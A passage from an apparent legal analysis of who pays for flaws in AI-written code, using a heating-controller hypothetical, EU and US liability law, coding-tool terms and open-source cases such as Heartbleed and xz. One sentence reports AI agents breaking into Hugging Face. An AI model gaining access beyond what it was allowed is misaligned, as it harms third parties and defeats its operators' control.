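Nobody can reasonably expect a model to write perfect code. Henneberg describes an article by Ulrich Schenk, who gives two reasons why providers of general chatbots will often escape liability for wrong answers. People use chatbots for so many purposes that the provider cannot foresee a specific use for any one answer, and users cannot legitimately expect every answer to be correct. An app that calculates insulin doses is different because it has one purpose and people will act on its results. Henneberg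 adds that a wrong answer can be a sign that the software worked badly, though the answer is not itself the defective product.

A coding tool falls between the two. Its provider may not know what a login check will protect, but it knows that people will run the code, and it may well advertise the tool for that purpose. Article 7 requires courts to consider how a manufacturer presents its product. The public may therefore be entitled to expect a tool asked for a login check to include the safeguards any competent programmer would, or at least to mention that they are missing.

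A single bad answer would hardly prove a defect, but an expert could give the tool the volunteer's request a hundred times. Two answers without the safeguard would look like ordinary imperfection, while eighty would look like a defect. The directive gives no number, so courts would have to decide how many failures amount to a defect. The family also could not prove a defect only by showing that the provider's next model includes the safeguard.

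When a flaw stays hidden for a long time, the provider may have retired the model before anyone can test it. The rules on evidence help the claimant more here than in a claim against the heating company. As the defendant, the provider would have to disclose relevant test results and any logs it had kept. The claimant could also more easily persuade a judge that proof is excessively difficult, because the dispute would concern an AI system itself.

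Under recital 31, a warning that AI can make mistakes, which the provider would cite in its defence, cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. The warning may lower expectations a little, but a company that advertises an agent for unsupervised work can hardly rely on small print telling customers to check every line. The same recital treats some carelessness as foreseeable use, such as a machine operator losing concentration, and a volunteer who skims a long code change after a day's work is in a similar position.

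The volunteer's review does not clearly break the causal link either. If the tool was defective, Article 13 would stop the provider from blaming the volunteer for overlooking the tool's mistake, just as it would stop the heating company from blaming the attacker. The heating company's failure to test with two controllers also would not release the provider. But if the volunteer had noticed the missing safeguard and published the library anyway, a court might conclude that this decision, and not the tool, had caused the damage.

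The provider's liability may also end earlier than the product maker's, so the provider's share may be hardest to collect for flaws that stay hidden longest. If the provider released this version of the tool in June 2027, the ten-year limit on claims against it would end in June 2037. The limit for a controller sold in January 2028 would end seven months later, and the product maker could face claims until 2045 over a controller first sold in 2035 with the same login check. Coding tools already on the market in early December 2026 fall outside the new directive unless their providers later modify them substantially.

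In the heating case, this is the better of the two arguments, but it may not be worth making. The family can collect far more easily from the heating company than from the AI provider. The heating company would then have to prove a defect in an AI model to recover part of €9,000, an amount that might not cover the expert's fee. The effort would make more sense if a thousand homes had flooded, or if the heating company were bankrupt and home insurers needed someone else to sue.

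### The Munich ruling on Google's AI summaries

A regional court in Munich has considered a similar question about text. On 28 May 2026, it ruled that Google is directly responsible for the AI summaries it shows with its search results (LG München I, 2026). The summaries had falsely linked two publishing companies to fraud and subscription traps. The court prohibited most of the statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation.

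In Germany, an ordinary search engine has to act only when someone reports an obvious violation of the law. The court did not apply this rule to the summaries, because the AI had worded and arranged them and had included claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. Google had introduced the AI, and only Google could influence its algorithms. Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that being able to check a statement does not normally free whoever made it from liability, and that the summaries would be much less useful if people had to check every link.

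The Munich ruling may not last. Foo (2026), in *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable*, reported on 12 June that Google would appeal. A Berlin court reached the opposite conclusion in early June and treated the summaries as another form of search result, according to The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable for AI-generated search overview* (2026). The Berlin case appears to be the trade mark dispute over imitation perfumes described in kanzlei.biz's *LG Berlin II*, so the two courts probably answered different questions. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, places the Munich ruling in a wider trend that includes decisions from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm.

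The security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders support holding Google responsible. In *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026), they compare Google to a newspaper, which chooses its words and is liable for them, rather than to a phone company, which only carries what other people say. They argue that companies that could blame the AI would have a reason to replace human writers, lawyers and doctors with systems that free them from liability.

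The essay's central principle is that an AI agent acts for the person or organisation that deploys it. Google answers for its summaries under this principle because it deploys them as well as making them. The provider of a coding agent makes the agent, but someone else puts it to work, so the principle suggests that the volunteer should answer for the code rather than the provider, or the heating company should if its own engineers used the agent. This reading fits the essay's example of Air Canada, which had to answer for its chatbot's promise of a discount.

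There are other reasons why the ruling carries over only in part. A false accusation can do harm as soon as someone reads it on Google's page, while a faulty login check does none until someone accepts the code and uses it. The court ordered Google to stop making the statements but did not award damages, and such an order requires no proof of fault. The court also left open whether Google has to check a summary before anyone complains, because the publishers had already complained. That question matters for a latent flaw, because nobody complains about one until it has caused harm.

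The court's answer to the argument that users can check for themselves is more relevant to code. People use coding agents to avoid writing and reading every line, and a provider that advertises this benefit cannot easily blame customers for relying on it. The court also thought Google could compare its summaries with the linked pages. Similarly, a coding provider could scan its model's code for well-known mistakes before delivering it.

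### The political argument

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. TCI Law's *Product safety and product liability* notes that the proposal did not include strict liability for AI systems. It would have made negligence easier to prove by giving victims access to evidence and letting courts presume a causal link in some cases. A family suing the provider over how it trained the AI would still have had to show that the provider had been careless.

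On 22 October 2026, members of the European Parliament argued over whether to bring such rules back. Alex Agius Saliba of the Socialists and Democrats called the withdrawal "a big mistake", Stanciuc reports. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted a new liability act that also covered the testing and development of AI. When a phone charger explodes, she said, people call it dangerous junk and hold the manufacturer liable. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act and accused the other side of "screaming for more regulation".

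The AI Act may prevent some harm, but it does not compensate anyone. The Munich court considered the Act in the Google case and found that it gives only a right to complain to the supervisory authority. The comparison with a charger also works less well when the harm comes from code, because several other people may test, change and combine AI-written code before it reaches a household, whereas a charger reaches the customer as its manufacturer made it.

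The new demands also respond to a different kind of incident. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI governance, told Jahangir that some members of the Parliament see gaps in protection when AI companies run experiments that harm others. Stanciuc mentions that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. An act written to address such attacks might not cover a login check that fails years after an agent wrote it.

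In the United States, the dispute is more about whether an AI system is a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against Character Technologies, which makes a chatbot app, after a teenager's suicide. The judge treated the app as a product where the claims concerned defects in the app itself, but not where they concerned the ideas or expressions in it. The EU court drew a similar line in the horseradish case. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeal court reviewed the judge's reasoning.

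The AI LEAD Act, a bill in the US Senate, would classify AI systems as products and let people sue their developers under federal law. Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it in September 2025. The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* examines whether claims like those in the American lawsuits would be viable in the EU, and treats "mere information" as a special case.

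### What providers can fairly object

A provider cannot know everywhere its model's code will be used, and the damage from a mistake depends heavily on the setting. This is a good reason not to make the provider pay for code that became dangerous only in a setting nobody had mentioned. But some code is wrong in any setting, such as a login check that accepts another device's token. The tool may also have information about the setting, because it reads the project's files along with the request. In the heating case, the agent was working on a library for controlling household devices, so it should have been clear that the code had to keep strangers out.

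Liability could also make cheap models more expensive or drive them off the market. Schneier accepts that the Munich ruling could be devastating for Google's summaries, and estimates that 16,000 faulty summaries appear every second. That figure is probably too high, because it assumes that every search produces a summary, but even a small error rate produces many errors when millions of people use a system. A large provider can insure itself against uncapped liability or raise its prices slightly, while a small one might have to stop offering its model.

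The directive's exemption for non-commercial open-source software only partly protects providers of open models. It probably covers a university that publishes an open-source model without a commercial purpose, but it may not cover a company that gives a model away to attract customers to its paid services. Where the exemption applies, a developer who runs the model on a laptop has no provider to share the cost with, which some people will consider fair because the tool is free.

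Holding providers partly liable may also encourage companies to use AI. TCI Law cites a 2020 survey in which liability risk was the most important obstacle to companies using it. A provider that took on part of this risk might charge more and still attract more customers.

Finally, users decide how carefully to review the code, and they may take less care if the provider pays for what they miss. The product maker's own liability limits this risk, and a court could let the heating company recover very little if it had never properly tested the login check. It seems reasonable for a professional team that reads every change to bear most of the loss, but much less so for someone who cannot read code and bought a tool advertised to such people.

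Providers can also use their terms of service to try to settle in advance who bears the cost. Those terms cannot reduce what a provider owes an injured family, but they may stop a business customer from recovering its losses from the provider, depending largely on contract law.

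## The view that contracts and negligence law are enough

A company that pays for a coding tool accepts the provider's terms before using it. People who think existing law is enough believe the two businesses should decide in that contract who pays for a flaw, because they know far more about the code's purpose than lawmakers do. Suppose full responsibility for security flaws would cost a provider €5 a year for a customer that makes a recipe app and €20,000 a year for one that makes heating controllers. If the law imposed this responsibility on every sale, the provider would have to investigate each customer or charge the recipe company for part of the heating company's risk. Under a contract, the recipe company can accept the tool without this protection, and the heating company can pay extra for a promise of compensation or spend the €20,000 on testing.

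Some software companies sell such promises. CrowdStrike, an American security company, gives customers of its Falcon Complete service a limited warranty that covers some of their costs after a breach, according to its report for the quarter to 30 April (CrowdStrike, 2026).

Supporters of this view also argue that whoever accepts the code is in the best position to check it, because the heating company had controllers to test and the AI provider had none.

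People outside the contract can still sue for negligence, which is a flexible standard because the only test is what a careful person would have done. In 1932 an American appeals court held the owners of two tugs liable for barges lost in a storm, because the tugs had no working radios to receive the weather report. Hardly any tug owners supplied radios at the time. A court could likewise decide, without new legislation, that a careful company in 2028 would run an automated security review on AI-written code, even if its competitors do not.

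### What the coding tools' terms provide

In Treude's study of terms of service, two researchers separately read 14 documents governing nine coding tools, including GitHub Copilot, Claude, Cursor and Replit, as they stood in February 2026. They compared how the documents deal with ownership, responsibility, data and automated use. All nine providers offer roughly the same bargain, in which the user may use the code freely and in return takes responsibility for whether it is correct, lawful and fit for purpose.

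The providers differ more in what they ask of users when something goes wrong. GitHub makes users fully responsible for Copilot's suggestions. Replit, Cursor and JetBrains go further and require an indemnity, a promise to cover the provider's losses. Replit's indemnity covers any loss it suffers from a customer's use of its platform, while Cursor's covers claims over unauthorised use, lawbreaking and content that users submit.

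The study is better evidence of this common pattern than of which provider treats its customers best, because it compares different kinds of documents. It uses the consumer terms and usage policy for Anthropic, but a 2023 service level agreement for Amazon's tool.

The kind of customer matters a great deal. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which apply to businesses, and Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), which apply to individuals, compare as follows:

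| | Business customer | Individual |
|---|---|---|
| Who must check the output | The customer | The user |
| Most that Anthropic pays | Fees for the previous 12 months | Fees for the previous six months or $100, whichever is more |
| Lost profits | Excluded | Excluded, as are nearly all other damages |
| What Anthropic promises to cover | Intellectual property claims | Nothing |
| What the customer promises to cover | Claims over its inputs and over forbidden uses | Claims over any product the user builds with the service, among other things |

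As the last row shows, someone who builds an app over a weekend on a personal subscription has promised to cover Anthropic's losses if the app's customers sue Anthropic. Surprisingly, a company on the business terms has made no such general promise about its products, although it is usually far better able to keep one. Courts may not enforce all of these terms, and the consumer terms state that some limits may not apply in some places.

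The business cap also works badly for latent flaws. Suppose the heating company's own engineers had written the login check using a tool sold on these terms, at €3,000 a month. The cap would be €36,000, or 3% of the €1.2 million emergency repair. If the company had moved to another provider at the end of 2027, it would have paid nothing in the twelve months before the attack in March 2029, and the cap, read literally, would be zero. A limit based on recent fees makes some sense when a service fails while the customer is using it, but it gives the customer little protection when code fails after the subscription has ended.

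### A promise about copyright, but none about security

Anthropic promises to defend its business customers if a third party claims that the output infringes its intellectual property, and to pay any judgment. The cap does not apply. The business terms contain no similar promise about security flaws. The provider might therefore have to pay for the heating company's defence if the login check turned out to be a copy of a competitor's code, but not if the check let an attacker turn off the heating.

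Even the copyright promise has large gaps. It does not apply to the extent that a claim arises from the customer changing the output or combining the output with other technology, and programmers routinely do both. OpenAI also covers some claims over output for its enterprise customers, but Treude notes that it excludes customers who switched off or ignored the relevant safety features.

This preference for covering copyright is older than coding agents. CrowdStrike also generally promises to cover its customers against intellectual property claims. An AI provider can estimate the risk of such claims fairly well because it chose the training data and can filter the output. The damage from a faulty login check is harder to estimate because it depends heavily on where the code is used. That is a good reason to charge customers different prices for security cover, but a weaker reason to offer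 none, particularly to a customer who has told the provider what the code is for.

### How American law treats faulty software

Kemper points out that the United States has no general law on the cybersecurity of products, only rules for particular sectors. Someone harmed by faulty software there mostly relies on state contract and product liability law, and on negligence.

In 1947 Learned Hand, the judge who had written the tug decision, turned the question of reasonable care into a formula. Leaving out a precaution is careless if

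B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm without it, and L the size of the loss. Suppose that testing a second controller would have cost the heating company €200, and that the missing check had a 1% chance of leading to an attack that cost €1.6 million. Then P × L is €16,000, and leaving out the test was careless. A claim against the AI provider is much harder to put into numbers. B might be the cost of retraining a model, and P and L would depend on thousands of projects that the provider has never seen.

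The duty of care can also be an obstacle when the two sides have never dealt with each other. The crypto lender Celsius sued the internet company Cloudflare, claiming to have lost more than $50 million after hackers attacked BadgerDAO, a platform Celsius used. Cloudflare argued that it owed Celsius no duty because the two had no contract or other special connection, according to an opinion in the case by the US Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of New York. An AI provider could make the same argument against a hotel chain it had never dealt with.

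A California law known as AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. In the heating case, nobody in the chain could escape liability by saying that the agent had written the check on its own. They could still argue that they did not cause the damage, that they could not have foreseen it, or that someone else was at fault. AB 316 also creates no new duty of care, and courts might well have rejected the autonomy defense without it, much as the Munich court held Google responsible for sentences its AI had composed. But the law spares injured people from having to argue the point, and it shows that lawmakers can correct one part of negligence law without replacing the rest.

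For the hotel chain, the biggest obstacle is the economic loss rule. In most states, a person who has suffered only economic loss cannot recover it through negligence or product liability and has to rely on a contract. In 2019 the Supreme Court of California applied this reasoning to businesses that lost customers when a gas leak drove thousands of people from their homes. The businesses had suffered no injury or property damage, so they had no negligence claim against the gas company.

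Software makes it harder to say what counts as property damage. *Negligence* (2026) describes a ransomware case in which a judge held that a company's complete loss of its electronic data was tangible enough to count, even though the loss was temporary. The judge also accepted that a company may sue for negligence in performing a contract. On this reasoning, a hotel chain would have a stronger negligence claim if an attacker wiped its booking records than if its rooms only went cold.

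Time limits are also a problem for latent flaws. Under the sales rules of the Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every state has adopted, a buyer has four years to sue over defective goods. The period normally starts on delivery, even if the buyer could not have known of the defect, and the contract can shorten it to as little as one year. For injury and property damage, the period usually starts when the harm occurs or is discovered, but some states also set an outer limit that runs from the first sale, such as ten years in Georgia and fifteen in Texas.

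### Delta against CrowdStrike

The dispute between Delta Air Lines and CrowdStrike shows how these rules work when a lot of money is at stake, although it does not concern AI-written code and the flaw appeared at once. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to its Falcon security software, which crashed more than 8 million Windows computers. Delta cancelled 7,000 flights. Delta puts the cost at $550 million, minus $50 million saved on fuel, according to Stempel (2025), in *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights*.

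Delta and CrowdStrike had signed a contract in June 2022 that limited their liability and excluded consequential damages (indirect losses such as lost business). Delta sued in Georgia in October 2024 on claims including gross negligence and computer trespass. CrowdStrike sued Delta the same day, blaming the airline's own negligence for the scale of the disruption. CrowdStrike also asked the Georgia court to dismiss Delta's case, calling it an attempt to get around the contract, NBC Philadelphia reported.

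On 16 May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe allowed Delta's claims against CrowdStrike for gross negligence and computer trespass to proceed, along with a narrowed fraud claim. Delta had argued that CrowdStrike would have found the error if it had tested the update on a single computer. The trespass claim rests on Delta's statement that it had chosen not to receive automatic updates. Delta had withdrawn its product liability claim before the ruling, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* (2025).

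The judge was less receptive to Delta's general arguments against the economic loss rule. She said the companies could have agreed to avoid the rule, calling both "successful, sophisticated business entities" (Transportation Today, *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike*, 2025). That headline gives a very different impression from Stempel's. Both are defensible, because Delta kept its most important claims but may collect little on them.

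CrowdStrike's lawyer, Michael Carlinsky, expects the contract to limit any damages to "single-digit millions of dollars", less than 2% of Delta's net loss, but the court has not yet decided the amount. In many states, a contractual limit does not protect a company that was grossly negligent, which may be why Delta has to try to prove gross rather than ordinary negligence.

The two sides were still exchanging evidence when CrowdStrike filed its report for the quarter to 30 April 2026, nearly two years after the outage. That quarter, the company spent $18 million, net of insurance, on the outage and related matters, which is more than Carlinsky expects it to owe Delta.

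Supporters of contracts can fairly say that this is how the system should work. Delta is one of the world's largest airlines and could have demanded a higher liability limit, paid more for one, or bought insurance. If it accepted a low limit in return for a lower price, it has no obvious reason to complain. The argument is much less convincing for a small customer that clicked "accept" on terms it could not change.

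### The hotel chain's €400,000

The hotel chain in the heating case is in a similar position to Delta but has less bargaining power. Suppose it bought 1,000 controllers directly from the heating company in January 2028, at €60 each. The contract limits the maker's liability to the price and excludes lost profits. The chain's €400,000 loss is after subtracting its savings on laundry and breakfasts, just as Delta subtracted its fuel savings.

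Without those two clauses, the chain would have a good claim. The controllers did not work as the contract required, and a company that sells heating controls to hotels can foresee that a hotel will lose guests if its heating fails. In the United States, a seller who breaks a warranty is normally liable even if it was not careless. In Germany, the maker could avoid liability by proving that it was not at fault, but this would be difficult because it never tried a second controller.

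With the clauses, the result in Germany depends on whether they were standard terms or negotiated. German courts review standard terms even between businesses. They generally strike out a clause that excludes liability for gross negligence, or that cuts compensation for breach of an essential duty below the foreseeable loss. If the limits were in the maker's standard terms, the chain might still recover the full €400,000. If the two companies really negotiated them, the limits would probably stand, and the chain would receive at most €60,000. It could well receive less, since lost bookings are lost profits.

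An American court would probably enforce the clauses in either case. The Uniform Commercial Code lets a seller exclude lost profits unless the exclusion is unconscionable, which courts seldom find when both sides are businesses. The chain would recover no more than 15% of its loss, and perhaps only the cost of new controllers.

Negligence law would add very little. German law protects health, property and similar rights, and the cold damaged none of the chain's property. In most American states, the economic loss rule would lead to the same result. A claim against the AI provider or the volunteer would face the same obstacle, and the chain has no contract with either. In France, where courts are more willing to compensate pure economic loss, the chain could try to sue the provider, but it would have to prove fault.

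Even a good contract claim may come too late. German law normally gives the buyer of defective goods two years from delivery to sue, so the chain would have until January 2030. Under American law it would have until January 2032. But if an American contract had shortened the period to one year, the chain's claim would have expired in January 2029, two months before the heating failed.

### People who never agreed to the contract

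A contract can divide a loss only between the parties who signed it. The family with the burst pipes never agreed to the coding tool's terms, and neither did a guest who falls ill in a cold hotel room. The heating company has no contract with the AI provider either, because the volunteer, not the company, used the coding agent. When a flaw enters through a free library, no chain of contracts leads back to its source.

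Negligence law may not protect people who have no contract with the company whose software harmed them. After the CrowdStrike outage, airline passengers who had no contract with the company sued it in Texas over costs such as replacement flights and hotel rooms. *CrowdStrike Defeats Air Traveler Class Action Over Mass Outage* (Bloomberg Tax, 2025) reports that Judge Robert Pitman dismissed the case in June 2025 because a federal law on airline deregulation overrides such claims. That reason is specific to air travel and would not apply to a heating controller. A panel of three appeals judges also rejected the case, and the passengers then asked the full appeals court to review it, according to *Flyers Ask Full 5th Circ. To Rehear CrowdStrike IT Outage Suit* (Chiem, 2026).

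Courts can develop negligence law case by case only if they get cases and explain how they decide them. The Fifth Circuit (2026) upheld the dismissal with the single word "affirmed" and a reference to a court rule, in an opinion not meant for publication, so future litigants can learn almost nothing from it. Many disputes over AI-written code will not reach a public court at all, because Anthropic requires its business customers to go to private arbitration, in Dublin for European customers and in San Francisco for most others.

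### Caps and the weaker party

Low caps are common in the security industry. Ilia Kolochenko, a cybersecurity executive, told Security Management that most vendors' contracts exclude or cap damages of the kind Delta wants. A customer may then win in court and still spend more on lawyers than it receives. Large customers can sometimes negotiate a better contract, but small ones usually have to accept the standard terms or find another tool, which will probably have similar terms.

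The Biden administration's National Cybersecurity Strategy of March 2023 proposed a law that would stop software makers with market power from disclaiming all liability by contract. The law would also have set higher standards of care for software in high-risk uses, while protecting companies that followed secure development practices. Congress had not passed such a law when the administration left office in January 2025. The proposal would have kept contracts but limited what the stronger party could put in them, much as German courts already do with standard terms.

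### How much review is reasonable

The coding tools' terms and negligence law both depend on someone being able to check the code. Treude warns that checking becomes harder as agents do more of the work. Suppose an agent writes 20,000 lines in a day and an engineer can carefully read 400 lines an hour. Reading one day's output would then take 50 hours, so the company would need more than six engineers to keep up with one agent.

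A court would have to decide how a careful company reviews AI-written code. Kemper argued in September 2025 that only manual review leads to secure software. If courts adopted that standard, nearly every company that relies heavily on coding agents would be negligent. If they asked what similar companies do, skimming the code might become acceptable because it is common. The tug decision allows a judge to demand more than the industry's usual practice, but the judge then has to say how much more. A judge might sensibly require a person to read the code that checks logins but let automated tests cover the colour of the buttons. No court seems to have made such a distinction yet.

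Evidence of careful work is also becoming less reliable. Kemper notes that a coding agent can write the risk assessment and the technical documentation as well as the code, so a company could show a judge a convincing record of checks that nobody carried out. The Linux kernel project requires a person to sign off on each change, but a signature does not show how closely that person read the change. Treude suggests recording separately who started a task, who approved the plan and who accepted the result. A court could then at least see what each person had a chance to notice.

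Learned Hand's formula works well for small and obvious precautions, which are easier to judge. In the heating case, the missing test would have taken only a few minutes, so a court that applied the formula strictly might find the volunteer careless too.

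## The view that people who give code away should not pay

The volunteer in the heating case skimmed a long change and skipped a test that would have taken a few minutes. People who hold this view can admit this was careless and still think the volunteer should owe nothing, because they earned nothing from the library.

Suppose the library earns nothing, and each year there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that someone successfully claims €1.2 million from its author. The expected cost is €1,200 a year, with no sales to cover it. A company could raise its prices or buy insurance, but a volunteer's cheapest option is to stop publishing, and many others would then lose code they depend on. The Eclipse Foundation, which hosts open-source projects, cites a 2026 industry report in which more than 96% of commercial codebases contained open-source code.

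Volunteers also cannot see where their code goes. In the Linux Foundation's *Understanding the Cyber Resilience Act*, the main objection to treating them as manufacturers is that they cannot send security patches to users they do not know. The point is slightly weaker for the volunteer in the heating case, who knew the library was for household devices. But the volunteer could not know that a company would put it into thousands of heating controllers, or that the company would never try a second one.

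There is little direct evidence that volunteers would stop publishing, because injured people hardly ever sue them. There is better evidence that volunteers are afraid. OpenSSF's *Grow CRA Readiness* (2026), a guide from an industry group for open-source security, lists fear of personal liability as the typical problem of hobby developers. The same group found that 66% of people working in open source were unaware of the Cyber Resilience Act and unready for it, according to Muncaster (2026), in *Two-Thirds of Open Source Community Unaware of Cyber Resilience Act*. An exemption will not reassure volunteers who have never heard of it, so a simple rule would help them more than a precise one.

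The essay *EU CRA* makes a comparison that weighs against this view. Governments do not regulate how people cook at home, but anyone who feeds a large group has to meet professional standards, even at a free charity dinner. A library that ends up in thousands of homes looks more like the charity dinner. The essay nevertheless calls the consequences of applying every rule to open source "terrible", and the comparison leaves out the product maker. In the heating case, the product maker took a free library and sold it as part of its product without testing it.

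### What the licence leaves to the company that uses the code

Open-source authors try to rule out liability in their licences. Under the MIT licence, one of the most common, users receive the software "as is", without any warranty, and the authors accept no liability for damages. Under the GNU General Public License, users of a defective program "assume the cost of all necessary servicing, repair or correction". The Apache licence allows a company to sell its own warranty for the code, but the company must then protect the original contributors against any resulting claims. Companies such as Red Hat have built large businesses on supporting code that its authors provide without a warranty.

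A disclaimer works only against people who accept the licence. The family with the burst pipes never saw it, so the volunteer cannot use it against them. It may not fully work against the heating company either. In Germany nobody can exclude liability for deliberate harm in advance, and a court would probably strike out a clause in standard terms that excludes all liability. Many German lawyers would then apply the law of gifts, under which a donor is liable only for intent and gross negligence. Skimming a change whose tests have all passed is careless, but probably not grossly negligent. A volunteer who hid a known flaw could still be liable.

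The heating company gets code it can read, the right to change it, and almost nobody to sue. The right to change the code is valuable because the company can repair the login check on the night of the attack without waiting for the volunteer. A buyer of closed software usually cannot do this.

### Heartbleed: the companies that relied on the code had not paid for it

OpenSSL is a free library that encrypts internet traffic. In March 2012 its developers released a version with code that lacked a length check. A German doctoral student had contributed the code, and a reviewer had overlooked the mistake. Anyone could ask a server to repeat a short message, claim that the message was much longer, and receive other data from the server's memory, which could include passwords. Researchers disclosed the flaw, known as Heartbleed, on 7 April 2014, two years after the release.

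The volunteers paid no compensation for the harm Heartbleed caused. Website operators had to repair their servers and replace their security certificates, and thieves took about 900 Canadian taxpayers' social insurance numbers. Equipment makers were still updating potentially millions of networking devices weeks later, according to CRN's *Heartbleed Prompts Open Source Donation From Cisco, Other Tech Giants*.

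OpenSSL's developers could hardly have paid for the harm Heartbleed caused. TechWell's *Linux Foundation Announces Initiative to Avert the Next Heartbleed* (2014) quotes a report that OpenSSL ran on 66% of web servers and had one full-time employee. The project received about $2,000 a year in donations, plus income from contracts. Help Net Security's *Tech giants back initiative for funding crucial open source projects* quotes Steve Marquess of the OpenSSL Software Foundation, who thought that the companies and governments that took OpenSSL "for granted" should contribute real resources.

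Some of the companies then did pay. The Linux Foundation asked each participating company for $100,000 a year for three years, eWeek reported, so one company's annual share equalled fifty years of donations to OpenSSL. By the end of May the fund had reached $5.4 million, according to Internet News' *Linux Foundation Core Infrastructure Initiative Funding Hits $5.4 Million* (2014). The money paid for an audit of OpenSSL and for two full-time developers. The $5.4 million was small compared with the cost of the repairs, and companies could have paid it in 2011.

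### Log4Shell: only the user can install the repair

Log4j is a free Java library that records what a program is doing. In 2013 its volunteer maintainers at the Apache Software Foundation accepted a feature, suggested by a user, that let the library fetch data from other computers while writing its records. This let an attacker make a server run the attacker's own program by typing a certain line of text into a login form or a game's chat window. A researcher at Alibaba's cloud business reported the flaw in November 2021, eight years after the feature's release. It became public on 9 December, and the maintainers released a first fix within about a day.

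The problem continued after the maintainers released a correction, because they could not install it on anyone's computer and many organisations did not know which of their programs contained Log4j. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel, reported in July 2022 that one federal department had spent 33,000 hours on its response, or roughly sixteen years of full-time work for one person.

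In January 2022 the US Federal Trade Commission warned companies using the library that it would pursue any that failed to take reasonable steps to protect consumers from the flaw. It cited Equifax, a credit bureau that had agreed to pay up to $700 million after failing to fix a known flaw in another free component. A month later Google and Microsoft put an initial $5 million into Alpha-Omega, a project to improve the security of widely used open-source software.

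Some companies misunderstood who they could make demands of. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the free download tool curl, received a letter from a Fortune 500 company that wanted answers within 24 hours about Log4j, which he had nothing to do with. He offered to answer once the company signed a support contract.

### The xz backdoor: the only person within reach was the victim

Most Linux systems include xz, a free tool for compressing files. For years Lasse Collin maintained it alone and unpaid. In 2022 several accounts complained that he was working too slowly, and he replied that he had mental health problems and that xz was a hobby. Someone using the name Jia Tan had been sending useful contributions since 2021 and gradually took over much of the work. In February 2024 Jia Tan published a version with a hidden backdoor that would have let its owner take control of many servers.

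Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found the backdoor after about five weeks because logins on a test machine took half a second too long. By then it had reached mainly test versions of Linux. Collin cleaned up the code, and the volunteers and companies that distribute Linux rebuilt their systems at their own expense. Nobody has publicly identified Jia Tan. The support that followed was mostly advice, such as a warning from two foundations in April 2024 about similar attempts to take over other projects.

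A claim for damages could have reached only Collin. The threat of a lawsuit might even have helped the attacker, since a tired maintainer who fears it has another reason to hand the project to a friendly stranger.

All three cases support the view that companies using free code should pay for their own repairs, but none involves a volunteer who publishes code that nobody has read. Collin and the OpenSSL developers wrote or reviewed their code by hand, which limited how much they could release. With a coding agent, one person can publish twenty libraries in a month, and the argument for protecting that person rests more on their not being paid than on the effort they put in.

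### How EU law protects volunteers

Article 2(2) of the Product Liability Directive exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. Under recital 14, neither contributing to such software nor putting it in an open repository counts as placing it on the market. The European Parliament and Council also presumed that non-profit organisations supply it non-commercially. The exemption ends if the supplier charges for the software, or requires personal data for anything other than improving its security, compatibility or interoperability.

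The exemption covers only strict liability. A family could still sue a volunteer for negligence under national law, but few lawyers would advise it when an insured company is liable for the same €9,000.

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) draws a similar line for security duties, but with more categories. On 27 July 2026 the European Commission adopted guidance on the boundaries of these categories. The law firm Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that free software is "under the responsibility" of whoever publishes it and has primary control over its development and releases, usually the maintainers. Someone who only contributes code is not responsible for the software. An individual maintainer who does not monetise it has no duties either.

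Organisations that give lasting support to free software intended for commercial use can be "stewards", a new legal category. A steward must have a cybersecurity policy and cooperate with the authorities. Depending on how closely it is involved in development, it may also have to report attacks. It cannot be fined for any breach, as Fermigier (2026) points out in *Cyber Resilience Act*.

| Who | Duties under the Cyber Resilience Act | Strict liability for a defect |
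|---|---|---|
| Contributor to someone else's free project | None | No |
| Individual who publishes free code without monetising it | None | No |
| Steward | Light duties, no fines | No, unless the supply is commercial |
| Seller of a library | All the duties of a manufacturer | Yes, though lawyers dispute this for source code |
| Company that builds the library into its product | All the duties of a manufacturer, including checks on components | Yes |

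Under recital 15, accepting donations that exceed the software's costs can be a sign of commercial activity. The European Commission softened this in the guidance, so that a donation link alone does not show an intention to profit, even if the donations exceed the costs. A maintainer who gives security updates only to donors is in effect charging a price. The Commission's March draft, *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026), counted an individual's reasonable living expenses among the costs that a price for bundled support may cover. The Product Liability Directive has no such allowance, so it might cover a maintainer who charges just enough to live on, even if the Cyber Resilience Act does not.

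The category of steward is less settled. Fermigier, who writes about free software in France, notes that the English text defines a steward as a legal person "other than a manufacturer", which seems to prevent anyone from being both. The French text prevents this only for the same product. The July guidance allows a company to be the manufacturer of the edition it sells and the steward of the free edition of the same software, which neither text clearly allows. The guidance is not binding, and the Commission can change it.

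### Why the €1.2 million repair bill stays with the heating company

The volunteer publishes the library and decides what goes into it, so in the Commission's terms the volunteer is a maintainer and responsible for the software. But because the volunteer is an individual and earns nothing from the library, they have no duties under the Cyber Resilience Act and no strict liability. A donation button would not change that. On the draft's reasoning, the volunteer would still have no duties under the Act if the heating company had paid them to add the login check, provided that the result was free for everyone. However, such a payment might create an ordinary contract with its own duties.

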